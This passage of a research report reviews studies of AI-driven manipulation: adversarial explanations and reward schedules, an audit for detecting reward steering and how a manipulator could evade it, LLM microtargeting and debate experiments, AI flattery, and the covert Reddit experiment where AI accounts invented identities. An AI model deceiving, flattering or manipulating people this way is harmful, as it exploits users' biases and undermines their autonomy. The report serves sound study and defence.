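In the harmful version, the explanations pushed participants to judge that men earned over $50,000 and women did not, and that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. Compared with standard explanations, the altered ones widened the gap between the groups' false positive rates in both tasks. For defendants, that rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom participants expected to reoffend. In the text-bias task, the altered explanations widened the gap in false negatives between Republican-leaning and Democratic-leaning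 texts. Li and Yin examined both kinds of error in all four tasks, and found clear effects in three of the eight comparisons and weaker evidence of an effect in a fourth, in the toxicity task.

The helpful version used the same network with a different target. Li and Yin statistically combined the AI system's recommendation with people's independent judgements and steered participants towards the result. Such combinations are often more accurate than either source alone. Accuracy rose in three of the four tasks. The exception was the toxicity task, where people who saw the standard explanations were already right more than 80% of the time.

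Participants showed little sign of noticing either version. They rated the altered explanations about as useful, transparent and easy to understand as the standard ones. The main exception was the toxicity task, where people shown harmful explanations trusted the AI system less than those shown explanations from one of the two standard methods.

This evidence is indirect, because the questionnaire had no question about whether anything looked wrong. Each participant also saw only one type of explanation, so they had nothing to compare it with. Genuine explanations could look odd too, since in the income and reoffending tasks those from one standard method matched the recommendation about as loosely as the harmful ones did. People may have missed the manipulation because there was hardly any sign of it on the page, which is a good reason to look for it in records of behaviour instead.

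### Turning the attack into an audit

In *Attractor Inversion*, a 2026 conference paper, George, Iyer and colleagues propose to do this with a network much like the learner model. Theirs has only four units, which makes it easier to work out what it has learned about a person. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) had shown that networks this small can predict choices well and that researchers can chart how they work.

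The chart plots a player's preference as a *logit*, the logarithm of the ratio of her probability of choosing the first option to her probability of choosing the second. A logit of 0 means she is indifferent. A logit of 1 means she picks the first option 73% of the time, and −1 means 27%.

A *fixed point* is a level of preference that stays put if the same thing keeps happening. Imagine a player who keeps picking the left square and keeps getting nothing. Suppose that each disappointment changes her preference for that square, *L*, according to this rule:

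next *L* = 0.8 × current *L* − 0.1

If she starts with a strong preference of 2, it falls to 1.5, then 1.1, then 0.78, and settles at −0.5. At that level the rule gives −0.5 again, so her preference stops changing. This fixed point is also an *attractor*, because preferences on either side of it move towards it.

In the two-option game, George and colleagues found that the fixed point for unrewarded choices of one option moved from −0.24 to +1.11 when an adversary controlled the rewards. If positive numbers represent a preference for that option, repeated unrewarded choices would normally leave people choosing it 44% of the time, but 75% of the time under the adversary. A second abstract of the same work reports no significant change in the fixed points for rewarded choices. George and colleagues conclude that the adversary targets particular parts of the decision process. This fits the tactic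 of rewarding the target option only occasionally, which works only if people keep choosing it when it isn't rewarded.

The audit checks for this shift. An auditor collects a log of a user's choices and the rewards that followed, fits a four-unit network to it and calculates the fixed point for unrewarded choices. The auditor then compares this point with the range found among people whose rewards nobody has manipulated. A fixed point outside that range counts as evidence that someone is using rewards to steer the user.

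### How far the audit has been tested

The published abstracts do not name the data behind these results. The two games match two that Dezfouli and colleagues used, and George and colleagues describe their network as a replacement for the type used in that study, so the data probably come from that study. The abstracts report no tests on new people or on a deployed app or website. They describe the audit as deployable but give no false-alarm rate.

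One result also looks too large for the behaviour it describes. In the self-control game, the fixed point for the rare symbol moved from −2.81 to +1.32. If the logit measures the chance of pressing the key, this is a rise from 6% to 79%, but the adversary in the original experiment caused only about two extra errors per person. This is probably because a fixed point describes what would happen if the same event repeated indefinitely, whereas the rare symbol appeared in only one round in ten. The network is then extrapolating far beyond anything the players did. A large shift in a fixed point may be a useful signal, but it does not measure how much someone was harmed.

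The audit may need more data than most services have on a single user. Ji-An and colleagues needed 500 to 3,000 choices per animal before small networks outperformed older models. Pooling data from many animals reduced this to 350 in one task. The two-option game has only 100 choices, and the traveller in the earlier example made 40 visits to hotel pages. The method is better suited to a mobile game or a gambling site, where one user can make hundreds of rewarded choices in a week.

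The auditor also needs a log of the rewards. The company that runs the service has one, but an outside auditor would have to obtain it or reconstruct it from what appears on the user's screen.

Drift can have innocent causes too. A shop that introduces an honest loyalty scheme changes its customers' rewards and probably their responses to them. A program like FAIR would presumably cause drift as well, and the audit cannot distinguish its purpose from MAX's.

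If manipulation is uncommon, even a low rate of false alarms could make most of the audit's warnings wrong. Suppose 10 of 1,000 apps manipulate their users, and the audit catches 80% of these but also flags 5% of honest apps. It would correctly flag 8 apps and wrongly flag about 50, so only about 14% of its warnings would be right. Such an audit could help a regulator decide which apps to investigate, but it would be a poor basis for warning users directly.

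A manipulator who knew how the audit worked could also try to evade it. The adversary in the two-option game already operates under a strict limit on rewards. Its designers could add a penalty for moving a user's fixed point outside the normal range, so that it searches for the strongest influence that the audit would miss. The audit might still protect users somewhat by ruling out the most effective schedules.

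### A list of people to protect, or to target

George and colleagues also report that a person's fixed point before any manipulation predicts their susceptibility. The correlation is −0.60, so people with lower starting points tended to shift more. About 36% of people resisted the adversary, and they had been nearly indifferent between the options at the start. The researchers suggest using this result to identify people at risk in advance.

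A manipulator could use the same list to choose targets. If the scores are jointly normal, as in the earlier calculation for Chiron, predictions with a correlation of this size would correctly place 70% of people above or below the median susceptibility. The tenth of users with the highest predicted susceptibility would average about one standard deviation above the mean. A gambling site could send its most carefully timed bonuses to the same users whose accounts a regulator might have checked first.

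However, the correlation may be less informative than it looks. George and colleagues seem to have measured susceptibility as the shift from a person's starting point, and someone who starts low has further to rise. If people's final preferences were unrelated to their starting ones, and both varied equally, the shift would still correlate with the starting point at −0.71, and each extra unit at the start would go with one unit less of movement. The reported figures, −0.60 and 0.86 units, are not far from these. The starting point may therefore predict how far people will move but be of little use for predicting where they will end up, which is what a seller cares about.

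It is also unclear how George and colleagues measured the same person's choices before and after exposure to the adversary. In the two-option game, Dezfouli and colleagues tested their adversary on different people from those who supplied the training data. If George and colleagues used these data, some of the individual shifts may come from simulations. A convincing test would record people's ordinary choices, predict who will be susceptible, and then expose the same people to an adversary.

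If the prediction passes such a test, who holds the list will matter a great deal. The company that controls the rewards could produce the list itself, because it already has the logs and could use them to fit the four-unit network.

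## Persuasion tailored to a predicted personality

A list of susceptible people helps a manipulator only if using it works better than treating everyone alike. If tailored messages persuade hardly anyone whom a general message would not, hiding people's profiles from advertisers protects very few of them. Researchers have mostly studied personality traits and demographics rather than measured biases, because advertisers can estimate traits and demographics from ordinary online activity.

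### Facebook ads for introverts and extraverts

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) describes three advertising campaigns that reached about 3.7 million people. Facebook let advertisers select users by their Likes, the pages and topics they had expressed an interest in, but not by personality. The researchers had a database that paired millions of users' Likes with their scores on a personality questionnaire, and they used it to find the Likes most typical of each trait. They then inferred each person's personality from a single Like, such as "Stargate" for introverts or "Making People Laugh" for extraverts.

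The first campaign advertised a beauty retailer to women, with some ads meant for extraverts and others for introverts. Each audience saw both kinds. Of every 100,000 women reached, about 15 bought something after an ad that matched their personality and about 10 after one that didn't. That is a 54% relative increase, but only about five extra purchases. Matching made no difference to clicks, though matching ads led to 4.6 purchases per 100 clicks and the others to 3.0.

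The second campaign promoted a crossword app to people high or low in openness, a trait that reflects how much someone prefers novelty to convention. Matching the ad to a person's openness raised installations by 31% overall, but the whole gain came from people low in openness. Those high in openness installed the app slightly less often after seeing the matching ad, though chance could explain that difference.

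The last campaign advertised a puzzle game to an audience that was introverted on average. A message offering a puzzle to wind down with after a hard day produced 15% more installations than the company's usual message, which promised "intense action". The campaign did not test the two messages on an extraverted audience, so the calmer one may have worked better regardless of personality. A further analysis by Matz and colleagues suggests that this does not fully explain the result.

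### Who saw which ad

Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in a 2018 letter that these campaigns were not true experiments, because Facebook decided which members of each audience saw each ad. A platform tries to show an ad to the people most likely to respond, so two ads aimed at the same audience can reach different kinds of people. *The A-B Test Deception*, a paper on field experiments in online advertising, calls this "divergent delivery".

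A simple calculation shows how much it could matter. Suppose that regular buyers of cosmetics make 30 purchases per 100,000 people whatever ad they see, and everyone else makes 5. If regular buyers make up 40% of the people who see the matching ad and 20% of those who see the other, the purchase rates will be:

matching ad: (0.4 × 30) + (0.6 × 5) = 15 per 100,000

other ad: (0.2 × 30) + (0.8 × 5) = 10 per 100,000

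These are almost exactly the rates in the beauty campaign, yet in this example the wording of the ads affects nobody.

Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's algorithm was highly unlikely to explain their results, because it would have had to show the matching ad to likelier buyers among both introverts and extraverts. The effect on purchases also held after controlling for age, but a platform has far more data about its users than their age. Delivery was uneven in the crossword campaign, where 18,210 people low in openness saw the matching ad and only 8,926 saw the mismatched one, partly because more money was spent on the matching ad.

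Facebook's own tools for comparing ads would not have settled the dispute. Braun (2024) explains in *New paper on using A-B tests for academic research* that these comparisons are not randomised experiments either, because the platform still chooses which users see each ad based on the ad's content. Other critics argued that the campaigns' figures refuted the case for psychological targeting. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2018) rejected this argument in *Reply to Sharp et al*.

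The retailer earns the extra money whichever explanation is right. But the cause matters a good deal to someone building a defence, because a warning about an ad's wording is useless if the wording had no effect.

### Political ads rewritten by a language model

Survey experiments avoid the delivery problem because the researchers decide who sees which ad. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) ran one to test what they call a "manipulation machine", in which one language model rewrites ads to suit a personality and another checks the result.

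They began with ten real political ads that had run on Facebook in the UK. A model scored each ad for how well its text would appeal to people high in openness. Participants rated the ads' persuasiveness from 1 to 5 and filled in an openness questionnaire. For each person and ad, Simchon and colleagues then calculated:

mismatch = |*z*(person's openness) − *z*(ad's openness)|

Here *z* is the number of standard deviations above or below the average. Each extra unit of mismatch lowered the rating by 0.07 in a first group of 440 people and by 0.08 in a second group of about 800. Simchon and colleagues then had GPT-3 and ChatGPT write two versions of each ad, one for people high in openness and one for people low in it. The effect shrank to 0.01 for GPT-3's ads, which was too small to distinguish from chance. It was 0.03 for ChatGPT's ads, which was small but statistically significant.

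Simchon and colleagues simulated 100,000 responses to show what such numbers could mean in an election. They estimated that moving from a typical mismatch to a perfect match would persuade 2,490 more people, and that moving from the worst match to the best would persuade 11,405 more. They counted a person as persuaded when the rating crossed 3, the midpoint of the scale.

That threshold makes a slight shift in ratings look like thousands of conversions. If ratings follow a bell curve centred on 3 with a standard deviation of 1, raising everyone's rating by just 0.06 moves about 2,400 people in 100,000 across the threshold. Nobody in the simulation has changed their vote. Simchon and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which rated persuasiveness correlated at 0.41 with people's attitudes or intentions, so the ratings are informative, but much of a gain in ratings may never affect how people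 vote.

Two further papers support some effect. In experiments with 1,788 people, Matz, Teeny and colleagues found that ChatGPT's personalised messages had more influence than its general ones (*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, 2024). Carrella, Simchon and colleagues found that ads matched to personality kept their advantage even when readers were warned that they were being targeted (*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, 2025).

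### GPT-4 with and without personal data

Experiments that gave GPT-4 facts about its audience produced conflicting results. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) recruited 900 people for ten-minute online debates against GPT-4 or another person. The researchers assigned each participant a topic, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, and a side to argue. In half the conditions, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

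When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than in debates between two people without it. This means GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent in 64% of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie (1.81/2.81). Without the information, its odds were 22% higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Human debaters were no more persuasive when they had the same information.

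Dividing 1.81 by 1.22 shows that the personal data raised GPT-4's odds by about 49%. The evidence for this large effect is weak, because only 150 people debated each version of GPT-4 and the difference between the two versions barely passed the usual test for statistical significance. The data also didn't visibly change GPT-4's style, which relied on logic and facts in both conditions. About three quarters of its opponents realised they were debating a machine, so knowing this did not reliably protect them.

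Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found no advantage in tailoring messages to individuals. They had GPT-4 write short messages on four policy issues while each participant was online, using up to nine facts about that person. The tailored messages moved opinions by 4.8 percentage points on average, compared with 6.2 for a single general message that GPT-4 wrote without any personal data, a gap that chance could explain. Using nine facts worked no better than using one.

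Hackenburg and Margetts also showed some people messages that GPT-4 had tailored to the wrong attributes. These moved opinions by only 3.1 points, clearly less than the general message did, so a manipulator who relies on a wrong profile can lose influence. Suppose a campaign's profiles are right 63% of the time, the rate implied by Chiron's trait scores. If the effects in this experiment carried over, its tailored messages would move people by (0.63 × 4.8) + (0.37 × 3.1), or about 4.2 points on average, and the campaign would do better to send everyone the general message.

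Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have relied on stereotypes of each group, or that the best argument for a policy may be much the same for everybody. Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz object that simple demographic facts were the wrong data and that rich psychological traits would have worked better. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts answer that age, race and party strongly shape political opinions and are the data campaigns have. They agree that their experiment does not rule out gains from better data.

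The debate experiment is evidence against this objection, because GPT-4 benefited there from the same kind of demographic facts. A more promising explanation is that a debater can use what it knows over several turns rather than in a single message. But Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, tested both customised and interactive messages, and neither was clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

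### Choosing an ad by measured reactions

A campaign can also tailor its persuasion by using data on how different people reacted to its finished ads to choose which one to show each person. Ben Tappin and colleagues tested this in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023). According to MIT News, they showed video ads about an immigration bill or a universal basic income to more than 23,000 people and trained a model on the responses. They then compared three strategies on another 5,000 people: showing the ad that had worked best overall, a random ad, or the ad the model picked for each person.

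Choosing an ad based on one attribute of the viewer, such as party affiliation, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the single best ad. Adding attributes such as age and moral values brought no extra benefit. The gain varied between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment that imitated a less common kind of campaign.

GPT-4 had to infer what would appeal to a Democrat or a pensioner, whereas Tappin and colleagues' model used data on how such people had responded. This may be why it succeeded where the tailored messages failed. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that such data are scarce in politics because a campaign rarely learns whether an ad changed anyone's mind. A seller learns within minutes whether a customer bought the product, so the hotel with its countdown clock is better placed than a political party to tailor its tactics.

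Some campaigns use personal data only to decide whom to reach. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (2026) concerns such ads and cites a large field experiment in which a social media campaign had no average effect on turnout but affected particular subgroups. Picking the right recipients can make a campaign more effective even if everyone receives the same message.

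### Personalisation compared with other techniques

The largest experiments on AI persuasion make it possible to directly compare the effects of knowing the listener and arguing well. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 language models discussed 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

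Hackenburg and colleagues personalised the conversations in several ways. The simplest was to tell the model how strongly the person initially agreed and the reasons they gave. In other versions, the team trained models on conversations labelled with such information plus nine demographic and political facts. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method added as much as one point in any experiment.

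| Change | Extra shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Personalisation | 0.4 |

These gains come from different comparisons, so they can't be added together, but their order is still informative. An instruction to give people information increased the effect of a conversation from 8.3 to 10.6 points, a gain five times that from personal data. Moral reframing, in which the persuader presents an issue in terms of the listener's presumed values, did worse than a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

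The information was not always true, and techniques that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. When instructed to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. A listener who wanted to check every claim would have had little time to do so, because conversations typically lasted nine minutes.

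A true gain of 0.4 points would also fit most of the earlier results. Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment was too small to detect a gain of that size, which lies within its margin of error. A 2026 trial of monitors for manipulative chats found no significant gain from personalisation either. The debate experiment suggests a much larger gain, but small experiments that only just reach significance tend to overestimate effects.

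Hackenburg and colleagues did not test personality traits, so Teeny and Matz's objection still has some force. But the models in the Hackenburg study had each person's opinion on the issue under discussion and their reasons for it. An extraversion score is unlikely to be more useful than that information.

### Who gives way to a persuasive AI

A profile could still help a manipulator find people who are easily persuaded by any argument. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) looked for such people as part of four experiments on trust in AI advice. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an advisor. The researchers told the advisor, usually an AI model, which answer to defend.

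In one experiment, participants last discussed a question that they had answered correctly and with great confidence, and the AI always argued for the wrong answer. For some participants, the AI had already been wrong in four discussions in a row. Among those who had not been told about these errors, the AI talked 48% out of the correct answer. Among those who had seen the correct answer after each discussion, it talked 21% out of it.

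After the conversations, participants in three of the experiments completed a questionnaire designed to measure susceptibility to persuasion. Their scores were only weakly and inconsistently related to the results within each experiment. When the three experiments were combined, participants who scored one standard deviation higher were 3.9 percentage points more likely to be persuaded.

Of the questionnaire's ten parts, need for cognition (a liking for effortful thought) had the strongest link to being persuaded. People who scored one standard deviation higher on it were 3.9 points less likely to give way. After a correction for testing ten parts at once, only need for cognition was still clearly related to changes in confidence, and its link to outright persuasion narrowly missed significance. Participants who claimed expertise in a subject were no better at resisting wrong answers about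 it.

These figures suggest that a list of susceptible people would be of limited use to a manipulator. The tenth of people with the highest scores average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so an AI would persuade them about 7 percentage points more often than average. If a manipulator had to estimate the scores from people's writing, with a correlation of 0.39 like Chiron's, the gain would be less than 3 points. Even this may be an overestimate, because the participants answered the questionnaire after the conversations, and being persuaded may have influenced their answers.

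The situation mattered far more. In the experiment with confident participants, assistants that could hold a conversation succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 17% for a one-line hint. A participant's confidence in the particular answer, which an AI can learn by asking early in a conversation, also helped predict whether they would be persuaded. Among people who started with the correct answer, the estimated chance of being persuaded was 82% for those who were 50% confident and 60% for those who were 90% confident.

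Of the tactics Jones and colleagues counted, flattery was the most closely linked to successful persuasion. The odds of persuasion were 1.8 times as high in conversations that contained flattery, after controlling for the other tactics, and 2.5 times as high when it appeared in the AI's first message. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference. GPT-5, which they used in the last experiment, flattered people in 8% of comparable conversations, while GPT-4.5 had done so in 40%. GPT-5 still got people to agree 83% of the time, even though 94% of those who talked to it correctly identified it as an AI.

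### The covert experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The accounts inferred users' age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. Unlike the people who debated or consulted an AI in the experiments above, these users did not know they were taking part in research. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed the 1,532 comments that the forum's moderators later released.

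The system wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, and an AI judge chose among them. Some of its accounts posed as people with relevant experience, such as a trauma counsellor. Jaidka and Ahmed found invented identities in 43% of the comments and claims of personal experience in 65%. Three quarters of the comments cited outside sources. The AI accounts made more appeals to authority and were more adversarial than human users arguing in the same forum.

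Jaidka and Ahmed also marked passages likely to trigger a cognitive bias. The most common cue, in 44% of comments, was for the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. One AI account, for instance, supported its argument by claiming to have met construction workers who understood politics better than most analysts. Cues for representativeness, the tendency to judge a case by its resemblance to a stereotype, appeared in 40%. Cues for confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, appeared in 24%.

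It is hard to say how much of this was tailoring. Jaidka and Ahmed found references to the other person's identity in 46% of comments, but they counted mentions of groups such as "teenagers" or "Americans", which a writer with no personal data could have made. A vivid anecdote also requires no personal data, because it exploits a bias that most readers share. The released comments do not show which accounts used personal data, so nobody can use them to compare personalised replies with generic ones. Jaidka and Ahmed also did not test which cues changed people's minds.

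The forum's users had little chance to defend themselves because they received no public notice of the experiment until 26 April 2025, more than a month after the researchers told the moderators.

### The profile or the technique

When people are persuaded through argument, general technique matters more than the listener's profile. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, a conversation full of facts shifted people's opinions by 10.6 points, and personal data contributed about 0.4 points on average. Hiding a profile completely would therefore remove about 4% of the influence, while cancelling the effect of the instruction to use facts would remove about 22%.

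Prediction still matters, but the useful predictions are about how people in general react to what has just happened. Hackenburg and colleagues picked the most persuasive replies using a model that had learned from 56,283 conversations how opinions change from one turn to the next. The adversary in Dezfouli and colleagues' games worked in much the same way, and neither system required information about who the person was.

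A defender can use general predictions in the same way. A browser extension that explains to every traveller how countdown clocks reset needs no bias profile, so it creates no profile that somebody else could misuse. A personal profile would be worth that risk only if it made the warnings considerably better, and one attribute that people already display openly, such as party affiliation, may provide most of the benefit.

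## What research on nudging and boosting says about protection

A browser extension can hide every countdown clock on a booking page, or it can teach the traveller to reload the page and check whether the clock restarts. Hiding the clock is a *counter-nudge*, a nudge that cancels someone else's, and teaching the check is a boost. Researchers have compared nudges and boosts mainly as tools for governments, but much of what they found also applies to protective software.

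### What each approach assumes about people

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) trace nudging to the research on biases that Tversky and Kahneman began. In this tradition, people's errors are widespread and hard to correct through training, so policymakers do better to use them. Supporters of boosting think people can learn to make better decisions if someone gives them suitable methods or presents the information well.

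Retirement saving shows the difference between nudges and boosts. Save More Tomorrow, a nudge, asks employees to agree now to raise their pension contributions with each future pay rise. People find it easier to give up money they don't have yet, and once enrolled, few bother to leave. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff sketch a boost with the same aim. It would teach simple rules, such as dividing savings equally among the available investments, and help people feel connected to their future selves. They do not claim that it would raise savings more than the nudge does.

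The disagreement about human competence comes partly from differences in how the experiments were run. Herzog and Hertwig point out that researchers in the 1950s and 1960s often gave people practice and feedback, and concluded that people were fairly good intuitive statisticians. Later research on biases mostly used written scenarios, without practice or feedback. Online shopping resembles the later experiments, because a traveller who hurries to beat a fake countdown timer rarely finds out that it was fake. She is unlikely to learn from experience alone, so a lesson has to provide the feedback that she doesn't get from the site.

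Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff suggest telling nudges and boosts apart by removing the intervention. If people return to their old behaviour, it was probably a nudge, and if the change lasts, it was probably a boost. The test has exceptions. Someone who eats in a healthy canteen for years may form a habit, in which case the nudge has worked as a boost.

Warnings and labels are also hard to classify. Cass Sunstein calls them educative nudges, while Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff say they largely overlap with *short-term boosts*, which improve a decision in only one setting. For example, the warning "This clock restarts when you reload the page" informs the traveller about one clock, but she may learn nothing that helps her on the next site.

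### What this predicts for a protective tool

| | Hiding the clock | Teaching the reload test |
|---|---|---|
| When the extension is off | No protection | Still works if she remembers it |
| On a tactic nobody foresaw | No protection | May help if she learned a general rule |
| Effort for the user | Almost none after installation | Time to learn, then effort on every use |
| If the maker becomes dishonest | She may not notice the change | She keeps the skill |

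These predictions follow from the theory, but they don't show which approach protects people better overall. Suppose the traveller meets 100 false clocks in a year, 60 on the laptop with the extension and the rest on other devices. If the extension hides 80% of those 60, it protects her from 48. The lesson can help on every device, but only when she applies it, so to do better than the extension she has to apply it successfully to more than 48 of the 100 clocks. If her success rate fell steadily from 70% to 30% over the year, the lesson would protect her from about 50, roughly the same as the extension.

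The comparison therefore depends on how long a skill lasts and how well it transfers, which researchers have to measure.

### When the designer has other goals

Herzog and Hertwig list conditions that make nudging questionable, including designers who are not benevolent, private companies that can build harmful choice environments, people with differing goals, and nudges that work only when nobody notices them. Online commerce can meet all four. A government can rearrange the food in its own canteen, but it does not control how every hotel site presents a room. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff see this limit as a main reason for boosting, since people can use a skill even where no benevolent designer is at work.

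A designer may prefer not to teach the skill even when teaching it is free. Hertwig and Ryall (2019), in *Nudge versus Boost*, built a mathematical model of a policymaker who faces a series of decisions with a biased individual and only sometimes wants the same outcome as that person. In each period, the policymaker can either nudge the person or, at no cost, boost them by permanently removing the bias. Boosting ends the policymaker's power to nudge, while nudging keeps both options open for later periods.

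The same reasoning applies to a company that makes a protective extension and also earns commissions from hotels. Suppose that in eight months out of ten, both the company and its users would prefer a lesson to a counter-nudge, and the lesson would be worth €1 more per user to the company each month. In each of the other two months, the company can earn €5 per user by steering people towards a hotel that pays it. If it taught everyone at the start, it would gain €8 per user but lose the €10 it could earn by steering them, so it keeps nudging.

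Hertwig and Ryall show that the outcome depends on how patient the policymaker is and how often the goals conflict. Real lessons also cost money, which makes designers even less likely to offer them. It is therefore useful to ask whether the maker of a protective tool would lose income if users no longer needed it.

### Whether boosts are morally better

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff argue that boosts respect people's autonomy more than nudges do, because a boost has to be visible and people can turn it down. Sims and Müller (2018), in another paper called *Nudge versus Boost*, tried to distinguish the two by typical examples and by causal mechanisms. They conclude that neither method gives a non-circular distinction that would make a policy acceptable simply because it is a boost. According to *Is boost the new nudge?*, Mapping Ignorance's summary of the paper, they favour judging policies case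 by case, taking the social context into account.

*The ethics of boost* (Bovens, 2025) gives an example of a boost that is also a nudge. Boosting researchers recommend that parents make family meals longer so that children eat more fruit and vegetables. The parents gain a skill, which they use to nudge their children. Similarly, a parent who learns to install a clock-hiding extension on a teenager's laptop is boosting herself and nudging the teenager.

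Bovens also argues that if people may nudge themselves, they may let someone else nudge them, such as a spouse who plans the meals or an elected government, provided the nudges are transparent and easy to resist. This is a good defence of an extension that the traveller chose and can switch off. It is a much weaker defence of a browser that hides clocks by default, because most users would not know that they had agreed to anything.

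Researchers also disagree about whether better understanding is always desirable. Bovens describes an infographic showing the outcomes of screening 200 women for breast cancer. Screening prevents one death, but three women go through treatment for a cancer that would never have threatened their lives. Britain's National Health Service gives these figures in its leaflet but declined to publish the infographic, which also shows that of the 12 women who survive after screening finds their cancer, 11 would have survived without screening. Bovens suspects that this would put some women off screening, and suggests that a health service might accept slightly poorer understanding to save more lives.

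Hertwig, Michie and colleagues (2025), in *A reply to Luc Bovens*, answer that the infographic leaves out false positives, and that women need fuller information to weigh such trade-offs. They don't trust organisations with vested interests, or officials who overlook differences in what people want, to decide for patients. The dilemma remains, since fuller information could lower attendance further. A shopping tool faces a milder version, because the traveller who understands that a clock is genuine and still decides to wait may lose a discount, whereas lower screening attendance could lead to deaths.

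Bovens's last objection is that focusing on individuals can distract from changing the system. He cites Nick Chater and George Loewenstein, who argue that companies and politicians like to shift responsibility onto individuals. Herzog and Hertwig acknowledge this risk, noting that the fossil fuel lobby promoted personal carbon footprints and that credit card companies pushed for financial education in schools. In their reply, Hertwig and colleagues describe boosting as one tool among many and say they support measures such as tobacco taxes. They add that people have to fight collectively for new laws.

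This reply shows that boosts and laws are compatible in principle, but companies may keep offering lessons as a substitute for regulation. A booking site could publish a guide to spotting pressure tactics and still use them. A rule against false countdown clocks would protect even travellers who never read the guide.

The exchange also contains a warning for tools that report people's biases. Hertwig and colleagues note that a label can help create the behaviour it describes, and argue that treating the public as deficient during the COVID-19 pandemic damaged trust. Hertwig, Michie and colleagues (2025), in *Moving from nudging to boosting*, recall that British officials expected people to tire quickly of staying at home, but adherence remained high. A tool that tells a user she is prone to scarcity bias might similarly discourage her from trusting her own judgement, though this effect is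 not established and needs experimental testing.

### How well nudges work

Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, combined 447 effects from 212 publications. On average, nudged and un-nudged groups differed by 0.43 standard deviations (*d* = 0.43). If outcomes follow a bell curve, the average nudged person would score higher than about 67% of people who were not nudged.

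Mertens and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, meaning that successful experiments are more likely to be published than unsuccessful ones. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data with a method that averages several statistical corrections. They estimated an effect of 0.04, which would put the average nudged person ahead of only about 52% of people who weren't nudged. In a separate reanalysis, Barnabás Szászi and colleagues estimated an effect of roughly zero.

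Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) argues that readers have drawn the wrong conclusion from these corrections. The statistical models behind them assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. Since 91% of the published estimates are positive and many are small, the models imply that a large number of negative results are missing. But the data could look the same if most nudges did very little, a few worked well and hardly any backfired. The published figures cannot show which explanation is right.

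Some nudges may work even if the average effect is near zero. Maier and colleagues wrote as much themselves, according to PsyPost's *Re-analysis of meta-analysis reveals no evidence for nudging*. Replication Index calculates that true effects vary around their average with a standard deviation of about 0.3. If the effects follow a bell curve, roughly 30% of nudges have an effect of at least 0.2 in the intended direction, and 21% have one at least that large in the opposite direction.

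Some of the variation comes from combining very different studies. The largest effect, *d* = 3.08, came from a cafeteria that served bigger portions on some days. Customers who finished their main course all got the same score, which made the standard deviation artificially small. Measured by the calories in the whole meal, the effect was about 0.80. The research blog Data Colada used this meta-analysis to criticise the general practice of averaging such different studies.

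Field results give a more practical estimate. In *RCTs to Scale* (2022), Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos analysed all the trials from two American nudge units, teams that test nudges for governments. Using the full set avoided selective publication. Across 126 trials with about 23 million people, nudges raised the desired behaviour by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. If a clock produced 15 extra bookings per 100 travellers, a counter-nudge of 1.4 points would prevent fewer than a tenth of them.

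Defaults seem to be an exception to the weak average effect. Herzog and Hertwig report that research on defaults shows no sign of publication bias. By contrast, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) corrected for this bias in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* and found no good evidence that climate interventions without financial incentives work.

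These results are less reassuring about manipulation than they may seem, because a shop can choose a nudge that works better than average. If ten tactics varied as much as Maier and colleagues' model implies, the best would have an expected effect of about 0.5. A large site has enough visitors to find that tactic by experiment. A small team building protective software has far fewer users to test on, so it may have to use a counter-nudge without knowing much about its effect.

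### How well boosts last

The best-known evidence that a boost can last comes from Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer, who taught people in less than two hours to turn probabilities into counts, as in the sepsis example. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff report that performance had not dropped after 15 weeks. This is encouraging, but the experiment gave people a clearly stated problem, while a shopper has to notice that there is a problem before she can use what she learned.

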